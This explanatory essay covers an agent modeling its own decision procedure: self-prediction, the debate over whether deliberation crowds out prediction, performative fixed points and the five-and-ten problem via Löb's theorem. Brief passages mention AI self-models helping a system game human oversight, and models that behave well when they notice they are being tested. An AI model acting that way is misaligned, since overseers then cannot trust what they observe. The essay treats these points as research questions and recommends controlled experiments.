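# Costs and benefits of an AI system modeling its own decision procedure

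## What it means for an agent to model its own decision procedure

An agent is anything that takes in information and selects actions in response, such as a person, an animal, a chess program, or an AI system that writes and runs software. Its decision procedure is the process that turns the information into an action, whether programmers wrote that process as code or training produced it in the weights of a neural network. Some agents also have a self-model, which is whatever they represent about their own decision procedure or the behavior it produces. An agent can use its self-model to try to predict what it will do.

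The difficulties this raises are older than AI. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) discuss Karl Popper's 1950 arguments that a physical predictor faces unavoidable limits in predicting its own future, though they do not find them fully convincing. Computer scientists later asked whether programs that can inspect their own code face similar limits, and researchers now study the question experimentally in language models.

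### The terms, with one example

Suppose on Monday Ana asks herself whether she will go to the gym three times this week. Her decision procedure is whatever process in her weighs tiredness, weather and work and determines whether she goes. Her self-model might be a rule of thumb ("I skip when it rains") or a diary of last year's visits. When she puts the chance of three visits at 70 percent, she makes a self-prediction, a forecast of her own action.

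On Thursday evening, Ana is still deciding whether to go. The probability she gives to going tonight is an act credence, which is the probability an agent assigns to taking an option it is still considering. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) describes such probabilities as the agent's belief that she will choose the act at the end of deliberation. Ana also needs action counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if she took an action, including the one she ends up not taking. For example, she relies on "If I stayed home I would sleep better" even if she goes. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Ana is calibrated if, over the many weeks in which she gives a 70 percent probability to making her three visits, she makes them in about 70 percent of those weeks.

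Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, collected 6,150 prediction markets in which 1,660 users of the platform Manifold asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym, and others bet on the answer. The outcome came true 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. Those prices mostly reflect the onlookers' judgment. The people themselves accounted for 38 percent of the eventual price movement toward the right answer, compared with 9 percent for creators of markets about outside events, so they had information that the crowd lacked. Having such information evidently doesn't ensure that people forecast themselves well. The earlier psychology research that Chen and colleagues review finds that people are too optimistic about their own tasks because they reason from their plans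 and disregard their past record.

### Four things a self-model may describe

The most literal self-model is a copy of the agent's own source code. A program can produce this copy by quining, which means assembling its full text from a template it carries. But a program with this copy may still be unable to work out what it does. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general algorithm can determine what function from inputs to outputs an arbitrary program computes.

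That function is close to what researchers call a policy, the rule that determines which action an agent takes, or with what probability, after each history of observations. Ana's policy would be an enormous table with an entry for each combination of weather, mood and deadlines. Two programs with quite different code can share a policy. In the mathematical framework of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), an agent predicts its own actions along with its future observations, so it learns about its policy the same way it learns about everything else.

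Rates of behavior are a much coarser summary. For example, Ana might go on six dry evenings in ten and two wet evenings in ten. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) test language models at this level in *Strangers to Themselves*. In one evaluation, a situation is a subject in a multiple-choice exam, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also define self-modeling by behavior in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. Their questions include whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer and how likely a given feature is to appear in its output. A report counts as correct if it matches what the model does, however the model came by that knowledge.

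Zeng and colleagues distinguish this from reporting internal states, such as the activations in a network as it produces a particular answer. For Ana, the internal state is whatever settled her decision on Thursday. An explanation of a single decision falls somewhere between a report of behavior and a report of internal states. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) separates explanations of what caused a specific behavior from reports of one's general properties. An experimenter can check an explanation of a specific behavior without examining the system's internals, by removing the alleged cause and seeing whether the behavior changes.

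Modeling one of these objects well is little evidence of being able to model the others. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd recalls studying the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then always ordering the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew beforehand what he would order, because she had an excellent model of his rates of behavior, even without access to his deliberation.

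### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Most formal theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He presses buttons, sees the results on a screen, and can work out what each sequence of presses would lead to and pick the best. He never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Emmy, the paper's other character, is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she reasons about, so her model of it includes her own action.

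Emmy will take only one of her possible actions, and the more she knows about herself, the better she can predict which one. If she becomes certain that she will not take action A, then A has probability zero in her model, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given A requires dividing zero by zero. She still needs an action counterfactual for A to compare it with what she does, but her model no longer provides one. The five-and-ten problem, in which a program that proves things about itself takes five dollars over ten, arises from this missing counterfactual.

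An embedded agent's size also limits how fully it can model itself. To model the world in every detail, it would have to model itself in every detail, including the model. Suppose the agent's memory holds 10 bits, and it uses 6 for its self-model and the other 4 for everything else. The memory has 1,024 possible states and the self-model has only 64, so each self-description corresponds to an average of 16 different states, which the agent cannot tell apart by consulting its self-model. A larger self-model would still leave some states indistinguishable unless it filled the entire memory, and then no memory would remain for reading the model or acting on it.

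*The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) gives a far more general result: no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the physics is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. Fields and colleagues prove a related theorem, that adding a supervisory layer to a system never yields a complete representation of the whole. They conclude that self-knowledge is fundamentally confabulatory, which seems too strong for self-models of behavior, at least if "confabulatory" has its ordinary meaning. Ana's diary leaves out nearly everything about her, but she can still check its forecasts against the gym's entry log.

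Quining does not escape the limit, because a program's text is usually a small part of the running system and leaves out the changing contents of its memory. A compact description can, however, leave most of the truth implicit. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its world yet be able to infer their consequences only very approximately.

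An agent needs time to infer its own decisions, and Lloyd shows that self-prediction has no general shortcut. His proof starts by assuming a method that can predict every decider's answer to every yes-or-no question within the time limit the deciders themselves observe. If the deciders and questions are numbered, one can build a decider that takes question k, uses the method to find decider k's answer, and gives the opposite answer. This new decider also keeps to the time limit, so it has a number of its own. On the question with that number, it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any fully general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision it predicts. The proof concerns only methods that work for every decider, so it doesn't rule out predicting a particular person's choices, as Lloyd's wife does with his lunch.

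### When the forecast changes the choice

Size and time limit an agent's ability to forecast its own decision. Seeing the forecast creates a different problem, because it can change the decision. Let p be Ana's forecast of the probability that she will go to the gym tonight, and let f(p) be the probability that she goes after seeing it. The forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after she takes it into account. Whether such a forecast exists depends on how she reacts.

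Suppose a high forecast makes her complacent and a low one spurs her on, so that a forecast of p makes the real probability f(p) = 1 - p. A forecast of 0.8 then lowers the real probability to 0.2, and if she corrects the forecast to 0.2, the probability rises to 0.8. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it produces.

Now suppose her expectations are self-fulfilling, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast from 0 to 1 is then accurate, so accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one to another. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short online essay, offers self-confidence as an imperfect example. People who believe they can improve put in the work and do improve, while people who doubt it get steadily worse. The essay recommends choosing the most productive belief. That may be good advice, but it makes the forecast a choice, and readers would be wrong to treat it as a neutral estimate.

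If instead Ana is contrary, and is certain to go when p is below 0.5 and to stay home otherwise, no forecast can be correct, because the true probability is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 whenever it is 0.5 or higher. Rummens and Cuypers study a mechanism of this kind that is simple enough to program into a computer, and stress that neither more knowledge nor faster calculation would help the predictor. The predictor may even know what will happen. If it announces 0 by default when it finds no consistent answer, it can foresee that the action will be 1, but announcing 1 would make the action 0. A friend who seals her forecast in an envelope can still be right, because Ana doesn't see it before she acts. An agent that consults its own forecast, however, discloses it to itself. In the decision problem Death in Damascus, which Khan analyzes, confidence in either option makes the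 other look better, so the contrary reaction comes from the agent's own reasoning about what is best.

The contrary case depends on the jump in f at 0.5. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses two standard theorems. If f is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. If changing the forecast also always changes the behavior by less than some fixed fraction of that amount, with the fraction less than one, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one. Randomizing at the jump can also create a fixed point. If Ana tosses a fair coin when the forecast is exactly 0.5, that forecast becomes consistent. MIRI describes reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about machines like themselves and avoid paradox by randomizing at such points.

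Even a single fixed point does not guarantee an honest forecast. Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, whose only fixed point is 0.4, and Ana's penalty is the squared error of her forecast. If she says 0.4, she goes with probability 0.4, and her expected penalty is 0.24. If she falsely says 0, she goes with probability 0.2, and her expected penalty falls to 0.20 because she is more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty whenever forecasts cannot affect outcomes.

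### Benefits, costs and kinds of evidence

A self-model may improve an agent's calibration. It also helps with long plans, which, as MIRI notes, depend on how the agent will act later. According to Meulemans and colleagues, it can also support cooperation between similar agents. It may make honest reports possible too, since a system cannot truthfully describe conduct it knows nothing about. But a self-model can also interfere with the choice it predicts, use up computation that the decision needed, or help a system game human oversight.

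Different methods suit different parts of this list. Philosophical argument can establish whether an idea such as act credence is coherent and what accepting it commits one to, but not how often real agents get into difficulty. A proof holds for every agent that meets its assumptions, and a single constructed case is enough to refute a universal claim. The contrary mechanism, for example, refutes the claim that a predictor inside the world can always be right. But the assumptions of a proof can be far from any working system. Demski and Garrabrant say they study agents that know their own actions because such agents expose a confusion about what choosing is, not because they expect future machines to fail in that way.

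Researchers can distinguish between sources of correct self-predictions if their experiments include the right comparisons. Zeng and colleagues point out that a model whose answers change in response to 5 percent of prompt edits can score 0.95 by always predicting "no change", so they subtract the score of a simple rule based only on overall frequencies. As a control, Blandfort and Pawar asked models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and this did about as well as asking them about themselves. They also found that training a model on its own record changed the behavior it was learning to predict, which is an instance of the fixed-point problem. These results hold for the models and tasks tested, and extending them to other systems requires further argument.

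Observing behavior outside the laboratory can show that something happens and, with enough cases, how often, as the Manifold markets do, but it is weaker evidence about causes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares claims that AI systems scheme with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, and recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes and include proper control conditions. If a system remarks that it is being tested and then behaves well, the transcript shows both, but researchers need a second set of runs, with the signs of a test removed, to find out whether one led to the other.

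## Philosophical arguments about predicting a choice one is still making

The example of Ana assumed that on Thursday evening, while still deciding whether to go to the gym, she could assign a probability to going. Some philosophers deny this. They accept that a friend could put the chance at 70 percent, and that Ana could have done so herself on Monday, but not that she can do so while she is making up her mind. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, coined the view's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction."

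Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions. On the weak thesis, an agent gives no option in its current choice a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, it gives those options no probability at all. Many decision theorists have accepted some form of the weak thesis, and its appeal is plain enough, since a person who is certain that she will stay at home seems to have nothing left to decide. (An agent that respected it would also never have to divide by zero when it considers an option.)

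The strong thesis is more surprising, and it forbids probabilities for some other events as well as for the choice itself. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would fix a probability for his choice, so the thesis also forbids him from assigning a probability to her worrying.

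### The betting argument

Credences are usually measured with bets. If a person considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar when it rains, her credence in rain is 0.3. This ratio of price to prize is her betting rate, and for modest sums it should stay the same as the prize grows.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for a person's own acts. For example, an agent might value option A at 10 and option B at 8, and be offered tickets that pay out if it does B.

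| Price | Prize if it does B | Betting rate | Net gain | Worth of B with the ticket | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 11 | Yes, and does B |
| 100 | 103 | 0.97 | 3 | 11 | Yes, and does B |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 9.50 | No, and does A |

The agent buys a ticket at a rate of 0.97, which would normally indicate that it is nearly certain it will do B. It also buys one ticket at a rate of 0.25 and refuses another at the same rate. Because the agent can make a ticket win by doing B, its decision to buy depends only on the net gain. Its bets therefore don't indicate any credence in B, and if credences are simply betting rates, it has none.

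Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same result in Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, the model for most later work on measuring belief. They picture Ramsey's agent as setting a bank of switches, each of which accepts or refuses a gamble. An observer works out the agent's beliefs from the settings. But a gamble on how the agent will set one of the switches just adds a fixed reward to that setting, so the observer can learn from the agent's response what it prefers, but not how likely it thought that setting was.

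Rabinowicz points out a hidden assumption in Spohn's reasoning, that the agent pays 100 for the second ticket only because it is certain it will then do B. If it bought the ticket and did A instead, it would end up with 10 - 100 = -90. Once the agent allows for that possibility, the price does matter, because buying this ticket makes sense only if the agent is more than 99 percent sure it will do B, whereas the ticket that costs 1 requires only a little over 50 percent. Spohn could reply that a rational agent is certain to take its best option. But then the agent can work out, before anyone offers a ticket, that it will do A, and it must give A a probability of 1, so the argument for the strong thesis would depend on denying the weak one.

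A repaired version of the betting argument needs weaker assumptions. Before being offered a bet, the agent thinks B unlikely, and afterward it thinks B likely, so the offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that this rules out betting rates for current options, but rejects the further conclusion that the agent has no credences about them. Hájek gives the example of being highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake. He was still confident before the bet was offered, so the bet is a bad way to measure that confidence. This seems sufficient to answer the betting argument.

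Rabinowicz describes a wager that would do better. The agent can commit to trading a ticket with a price of 30 and a prize of 100, without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell. This ignorance means the commitment gives it no new motive to act either way. If its credence in B is 0.3, it expects to break even whether it buys or sells. If its credence is 0.4, buying would gain it 10 on average and selling would lose it 10, so an agent that guards against the worse case refuses. Rabinowicz concedes that such complete ignorance is very rare, and Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty would give a different answer. The example still shows that an act credence can have some connection to betting.

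### Levi's worry about empty rules

Levi instead uses bets to argue that an agent who assigns credences to its own acts is left with only one option. Suppose that the agent who prefers A can buy a ticket that pays 100 if it does A. It intends to do A anyway, so it loses nothing even at a price of 100. Its fair betting rate for A is therefore 1. If that rate is its credence, it is certain that it will do A, and by the weak thesis B is no longer an option. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, regards this as fatal to any theory of rational choice, because the rule "take the best available option" excludes nothing when only the best option is available. He says an agent may coherently have act credences provided that it does not use them to calculate expected values, but in that case they are useless.

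Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do A and buy the ticket together without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but would not accelerate if she doubted that she would swerve. Levi answers that an agent in control of both acts cannot have this doubt, and that an agent who does have it is predicting and has stopped deliberating. Levi probably has the better argument, but if the betting rate of 1 comes from the agent's control over A, it is a poor measure of how likely the agent thought A was, as Rabinowicz concludes.

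Hájek replies that even if an agent is certain it will choose the best option, it may not yet know which option that is. Somebody may be sure of picking the best of five flats and still need a week to compare them, during which all five remain possible. A sensible agent also doesn't have to be certain of its own rationality. Levi could stipulate an ideal agent that sees the best option at once, but Hájek points out that such an agent has no deliberating to do. The argument therefore fails for any agent that needs time to think, including every human and every computer.

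### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn has a simpler argument, which he told Rabinowicz is what makes the strong thesis so plausible. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability given that option. This calculation doesn't include the probability that the chooser will take the option. She takes whichever option has the highest expected value, so there seems to be no reason to attribute to her a probability that she never uses.

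Rabinowicz replies that Ana had such a number on Monday, and that she would need a reason to discard it, since starting to deliberate does not undermine the evidence behind it. Keeping it might even save her effort, because an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose deserves little of her time. Spohn responds, in a note Rabinowicz prints, that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberating. That defends the theory but not the thesis in dispute, which is about agents who deliberate.

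In some problems, an agent's credence about what she will choose, her act credence, affects the values she is comparing. In Death in Damascus, a traveler must go to Aleppo or Damascus, knowing that Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted she would choose. Gallow analyzes the case in *Decision and foreknowledge* using causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would bring about. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and Death's predictions are perfect. If the traveler is 70 percent confident that she will go to Aleppo, she must be 70 percent confident that Death is there, so Aleppo is worth 0.3 and Damascus 0.7. Without an act credence, she could not put a value on either trip. Hájek takes this as evidence that causal decision theory needs act credences. Levi accepts the connection but concludes that puzzles of this kind are not proper decision problems.

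Hájek's other examples suggest that Levi's position conflicts with existing work in decision theory and game theory. The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process in which an agent repeatedly raises its credence in the options that currently look better than average, until it settles. Game theorists who use correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through signals, usually assume that each player has probabilities for its own moves. Spohn's argument holds for Ana's evening at the gym, where nothing else depends on what she expects to do. It fails when other agents are predicting her, or when her own expectations affect what she believes about the world.

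The decision theorist James Joyce argues that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to go to the gym. To regard going as under her control, she must believe that deciding to go would make her go. On Joyce's account, she reaches a decision by becoming confident that she has decided. This belief is unusual because it helps make itself true. A free agent can therefore set aside her track record while she deliberates, and her belief will still match the evidence once she has formed it.

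Joyce's account is a good answer to the worry that people cannot regard themselves as free while predicting what they will do, but it is less convincing as proof that agents must have act credences. As Liu and Price observe, the first step needs only a conditional belief, "if I decide to go, I will go", and Ramsey thought that people could hold such beliefs without any definite credence in the condition. The second step depends on counting an intention as a kind of belief, which Ramsey did not do.

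### What survives once the terms are clear

Liu and Price attribute most of the quarrel to different uses of the word "belief". Joyce says that a deliberating agent has a special belief that is not constrained by prior evidence, while Ramsey says that she has an intention and no belief yet, but both describe the same process. The word "agent" causes similar trouble. Suppose a man's phone has a digital assistant that uses his restaurant bookings and purchases to estimate what he will do. The man and his phone together have a credence about his current choice, even if the man alone has none.

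*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) responds to Hájek's objection that credences about one's own choices would have to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. Liu and Price offer the example of Miss Marple, who was 75 percent sure before lunch that the butler did it. She learned something important at lunch and is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75 percent, and she has no new figure yet. Anything that takes time to update will have gaps like this. The comparison helps explain how the gaps could occur, but it doesn't show that they must, because Marple could keep a provisional figure in mind as she walks. Liu and Price acknowledge this and say that the question is then whether to call that figure a credence.

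Some philosophers defend a more substantial argument, based on what Richard Moran calls transparency. A person who wants to know whether she believes it is raining normally considers the weather rather than her own mind. Choices work in a similar way. When a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, he thinks about whether he wants toast. If she then asks whether he expects to order toast, he can only hear this as the first question again. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws the same distinction between asking whether you will lose and asking whether to lose. Settling the second question also gives you a view of your future, but that view rests on your reasons for acting.

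Transparency answers one of Hájek's best objections. He points out that people usually have more evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, including slight inclinations that nobody else can detect, so it would be odd if only they lacked a credence. He also imagines someone who forms credences about a stranger's decision from detailed information, then discovers that she is the stranger, and he asks why her credences should disappear. Liu and Price reply that she now has to settle the question herself, and that settling it is a different way of coming to know the answer, which replaces reliance on evidence while she is deciding.

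This is persuasive as a description of taking responsibility for a choice, but it keeps the thesis true partly by definition. Liu and Price exclude the phone from the agent because it does not share responsibility for the decision, and they grant that the thesis fails for anyone who draws the agent's boundary more widely. Transparency gives no reason to think that a system could not run a forecast of its choice alongside the process that makes the choice. Rabinowicz considers a mind divided in this way, with one module for credences and another for choices, and asks why anyone would need to hide the forecast from the choice module if it does no harm there.

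### Choices that are hard to carry out

Vavova replies in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016) that Hájek refuted the easy versions of the thesis but missed the best one. In his cases, such as choosing between red and white wine, deciding is nearly the same as doing. Vavova borrows a harder case from Berislav Marušić, in which a woman wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions. In a second version, she trains reliably but can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which she has a 30 percent chance of doing.

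A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both versions, but Vavova argues that the woman herself should not view them alike, because she controls whether she keeps up her training but not whether she wins the lottery. If she bets against herself in both, she treats something under her control as though it weren't, and may bring about her own failure. Vavova says that deliberation "complicates" prediction, but does not conclude that the woman has no credence or that she should ignore her record. A smoker who knows how hard it is to quit, for example, can line up support and avoid trying during a stressful month.

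This improves on the original thesis but leaves open what probability the runner should give. Vavova suggests that the runner might put her chance of success above 30 percent, or keep that figure and trust it less. The first option is hard to reconcile with calibration. If everyone with her record says 60 percent, about 30 percent of them will still keep their resolutions, unless saying it makes them train harder. If it does, the runner is choosing between fixed points, which are predictions that would be accurate if she made them, and has not read the evidence better than the bookmaker.

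The second possibility fits better with *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), which argues that people can sometimes use self-prediction in deliberation, but only in a limited role. The standards that would guide a fully rational and strong-willed person still partly apply to people who will fall short of them. On this view, the runner can plan around her weakness, but it does not determine what she ought to do.

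### Choosing with foreknowledge

Gallow considers a more extreme situation, in which the chooser knows about a future event because the event itself caused that knowledge, as if an oracle had seen it happen. Gallow calls this foreknowledge. Whether or not it is possible, the cases help distinguish between what a chooser learns from a forecast and what the forecast leaves open.

In the simplest case, an oracle announces that a fair coin will land tails, and someone offers a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads. Since nothing the chooser does affects the coin, she can treat this foreknowledge like any other information and should refuse the bet.

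In a harder case, a pauper is about to go into battle and could spend his life savings on armor. His chance of survival is 10 percent without it and 90 percent with it. The oracle says that he will survive, so he is tempted to save his money. Gallow warns that this does not mean he will survive whether or not he buys the armor. If he does buy it, the armor is very likely the reason the oracle saw him alive.

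Under causal decision theory, whether the pauper should buy depends on how confident he is that he will. If he values his life ten times as much as his savings, buying is better when his confidence is above 20 percent and worse when it is below. Gallow considers this dependence a defect of the theory, though one already known from the Death in Damascus case.

An oracle may also predict the choice itself. Suppose a woman can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle says that she will take the $1. Gallow advises her to take the $100. Her situation is like that of a man who knows that he will stay in bed and miss an important meeting, and concludes that he has no reason to get up. His knowledge depends on his staying in bed, so it cannot excuse him for doing so. Likewise, the prophecy cannot excuse the woman for taking the $1. If she thinks seriously about the $100 and begins to reach for it,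 she should become less confident that the oracle was right or that she remembered the prophecy correctly.

Gallow's account improves on the weak thesis. Suppose a woman offered $1 or $100 is certain she will take the $1. On Gallow's account, the $100 is still an option for her, whereas Levi would say it no longer is. Gallow's account holds that good deliberation can overturn her certainty, and that she goes wrong if she treats it as fixed while comparing the two amounts.

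### Whether anyone can always predict a free agent

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell asks whether an observer with complete information about a free agent and its situation can always predict what the agent will do, if the agent's decision procedure contains no randomness. Unlike the crowding-out thesis, this question covers predictions by other people. A negative answer would also be a weaker claim in one respect, since it would mean only that some predictions must fail.

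Askell gives the example of Bob, who, like the contrary Ana, does the opposite of any forecast he sees. Researchers ask a highly accurate prediction machine what Bob will do after he sees its answer. Three assumptions cannot all be true: some process accurately predicts every process, some process always acts contrary to the prediction it receives, and someone can connect the two.

Askell also discusses which assumption to give up. The usual answer to the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, is that no such universal predictor exists. The usual answer to the paradox of the time traveler who sets out to kill his own grandfather is that he cannot succeed. Askell finds it implausible that Bob could never defy somebody else's forecast, but self-prediction may be different. If Bob cannot help forming an accurate forecast between intending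 to act and acting, he will never defy his own forecast. Askell concludes that the limit may well be real but is not very worrying, because it arises where the forecast influences what it predicts. The argument also has little to do with freedom, since a short deterministic program could take Bob's place.

Bob's case challenges Joyce's view that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Askell notes that if Bob enjoys confounding expectations, a forecast of his behavior gives him a good reason to act differently. Liu and Price would say his reason is that somebody made the forecast, which he can take into account without still believing the forecast.

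### When a self-prediction helps or harms the chooser

Self-prediction is most clearly useful for later choices, which Levi and Ramsey both exempt from the thesis. Rabinowicz gives a game in which the first player can stop at once, leaving each player with 9, or pass the move to a second player. The second player can end the game with 0 for each, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between 10 for each and 0 for each. Even if the second player is sure to pass the move back, the first player should begin by passing only if she is more than 90 percent confident that she will choose the 10 at the end. If she cannot predict that later choice, she has no basis for deciding whether to pass.

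An agent's forecast of a choice it is still making is useful when it shows how difficult the act will be, or when other agents are acting on their own forecasts. It does harm when the agent lets it replace comparing the options, as the man who stays in bed does. None of the arguments shows that merely assigning a probability to one's own act damages a decision.

These arguments leave open how an agent should revise its credences and preferences together, and whether that revision ever ends. Answering those questions requires a mathematical model of the agent, and so does resolving a problem that Gallow's advice does not address. The woman who hears that she will take $1 can doubt the oracle or her own memory, but a program that has proved from its own source code what it will do has no comparable reason for doubt. Whether the program can still compare its options properly depends on how its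 designers have defined its action counterfactuals.

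## Proofs that self-knowledge can lead to the worse choice

The comparison can fail even in a program of a few lines. The program values only money and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It has its own source code and a correct description of its world, yet if it reasons for long enough, it takes the five. Researchers in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out this example, the five-and-ten problem, in the early 2010s.

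Demski and Garrabrant present it as two programs, which in plain words run as follows:

```
AGENT
  Search for a long time for a proof of a statement of this form:
     "if AGENT outputs 5, WORLD outputs x, and
      if AGENT outputs 10, WORLD outputs y"    (x and y can be 0, 5 or 10)
  If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, output 5.
  Otherwise, output 10.
```

WORLD
  If AGENT outputs 10, output 10.
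  If AGENT outputs 5, output 5.
```

WORLD outputs the amount of money the agent receives. Each program refers to the other, and the agent refers to itself, which quining makes possible. An outsider can easily see that the agent should take the ten. The design also looks sensible, since the agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five pays more, and the five pays less. The agent finds such a proof anyway. Understanding how requires knowing what "if" means in logic, what provability means, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

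### "If", "provable" and Löb's theorem

In formal logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. Logicians call a statement that is true for this reason vacuously true. If Ana stayed home last night, then "if Ana went to the gym last night, she lifted a car" is vacuously true, but the action counterfactual "if she had gone, she would have lifted a car" is false. The agent in the example reasons only with the logical "if". Once it takes the five, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is vacuously true, and so is the same statement with any other sum in place of "nothing".

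A statement is provable in a formal theory if it follows from the theory's axioms by fixed rules. The usual example of such a theory is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms about whole numbers. Because numbers can encode statements, proofs and programs, Peano Arithmetic can express claims such as "this program outputs 5" and "this statement has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". Logicians write □P for "P is provable".

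The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts how Kurt Gödel constructed a statement that asserts its own unprovability. The statement has no proof, so it is true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a statement that asserts its own provability. Löb answered with a more general result. If a theory proves □P → P, meaning that P is true if it is provable, then the theory also proves P.

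This is odd because mathematicians trust Peano Arithmetic and so accept □P → P for every P, yet the theory can prove it only when it also proves P. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since a consistent theory has no proof of "0 = 1". If the theory could prove that claim, by Löb's theorem it would also prove "0 = 1". A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

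The proof of Löb's theorem uses a trick of Gödel's that produces a self-referring statement. For any P, there is a statement B that is provably equivalent to "if B is provable, then P". Assume that the theory proves □P → P. It can then reason like this:

1. Suppose B is provable. Then "if B is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to B.
2. If B is provable, the theory can also prove that B is provable, by checking the proof.
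3. These two results together yield a proof of P. So if B is provable, P is provable.
4. By assumption, if P is provable, P is true. So if B is provable, P is true.
5. That last sentence is equivalent to B, so the theory has now proved B.
6. Since B is provable, P follows.

### How the agent comes to take the five

Let P be the statement "if the agent outputs 5, the world outputs 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the world outputs 0". The argument runs as follows:

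1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent's code makes it output 5.
4. The world then outputs 5, so "if the agent outputs 5, the world outputs 5" is true.
5. The agent does not output 10, so "if the agent outputs 10, the world outputs 0" is vacuously true.
6. Both parts of P are true. So if P is provable, P is true.
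7. All of this follows from the text of the two programs, so the theory can carry out the same reasoning. It proves □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
9. The agent's search finds the proof, and the agent takes the five.

Every line of the agent's proof is correct. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because it shows that an action has a bad result, but is valid only because the agent does not take that action. The agent refuses the ten because it has proved that the ten pays nothing, and it could prove this because it refuses the ten. More thought would not help, since the agent has made no logical error to discover.

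In step 2, "provable" means that a proof of some length exists, but the agent searches for only a limited time. The post *question issue with the 5 10 problem* therefore objects that the whole argument treats "provable" as if it meant "found by this particular search". Informal versions of the argument do have this gap, but logicians can close it. An agent that searches without any limit will eventually find every proof that exists, so the steps hold for that agent as written. For limited searches, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduces a version of Löb's theorem that applies to reasoners with bounded memory and speed. An agent that stops searching too early finds no proof and takes the ten, so it makes the right choice only because its search failed.

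The same post adds that an agent of this kind is certain from the start to take at most $5, so its behavior should surprise nobody. That is true of the finished program, but a programmer would struggle to see it in the code. In a discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the argument, Demski recalls that somebody once seriously proposed a very similar agent.

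### Whether the example is rigged

The agent takes the ten unless it finds a certain proof, in which case it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this asymmetry was a slight cheat. One might ask whether the same argument could be used to prove that the agent takes the ten.

The argument that the agent outputs 5 has no counterpart for 10, and readers of abramdemski and Garrabrant worked out why. Let Q be "if the agent outputs 10, the world outputs 10, and if the agent outputs 5, the world outputs 0", and suppose Q is provable. To conclude that the agent outputs 10, the theory would have to prove that the search finds no proof in favor of the five. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including statements in favor of the five, so the theory would need to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The argument for the five avoids this problem because it only needs a proof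 to exist.

If a programmer reversed the code, so that the agent took the ten on finding a proof and the five by default, the same Löbian argument would lead it to take the ten. Demski grants this but replies that every search has to treat the options in some order. People who write theorem provers normally think of the proofs as already fixed, so they don't usually ask whether the search order could affect which statements about the agent are true. They might therefore favor the five by accident.

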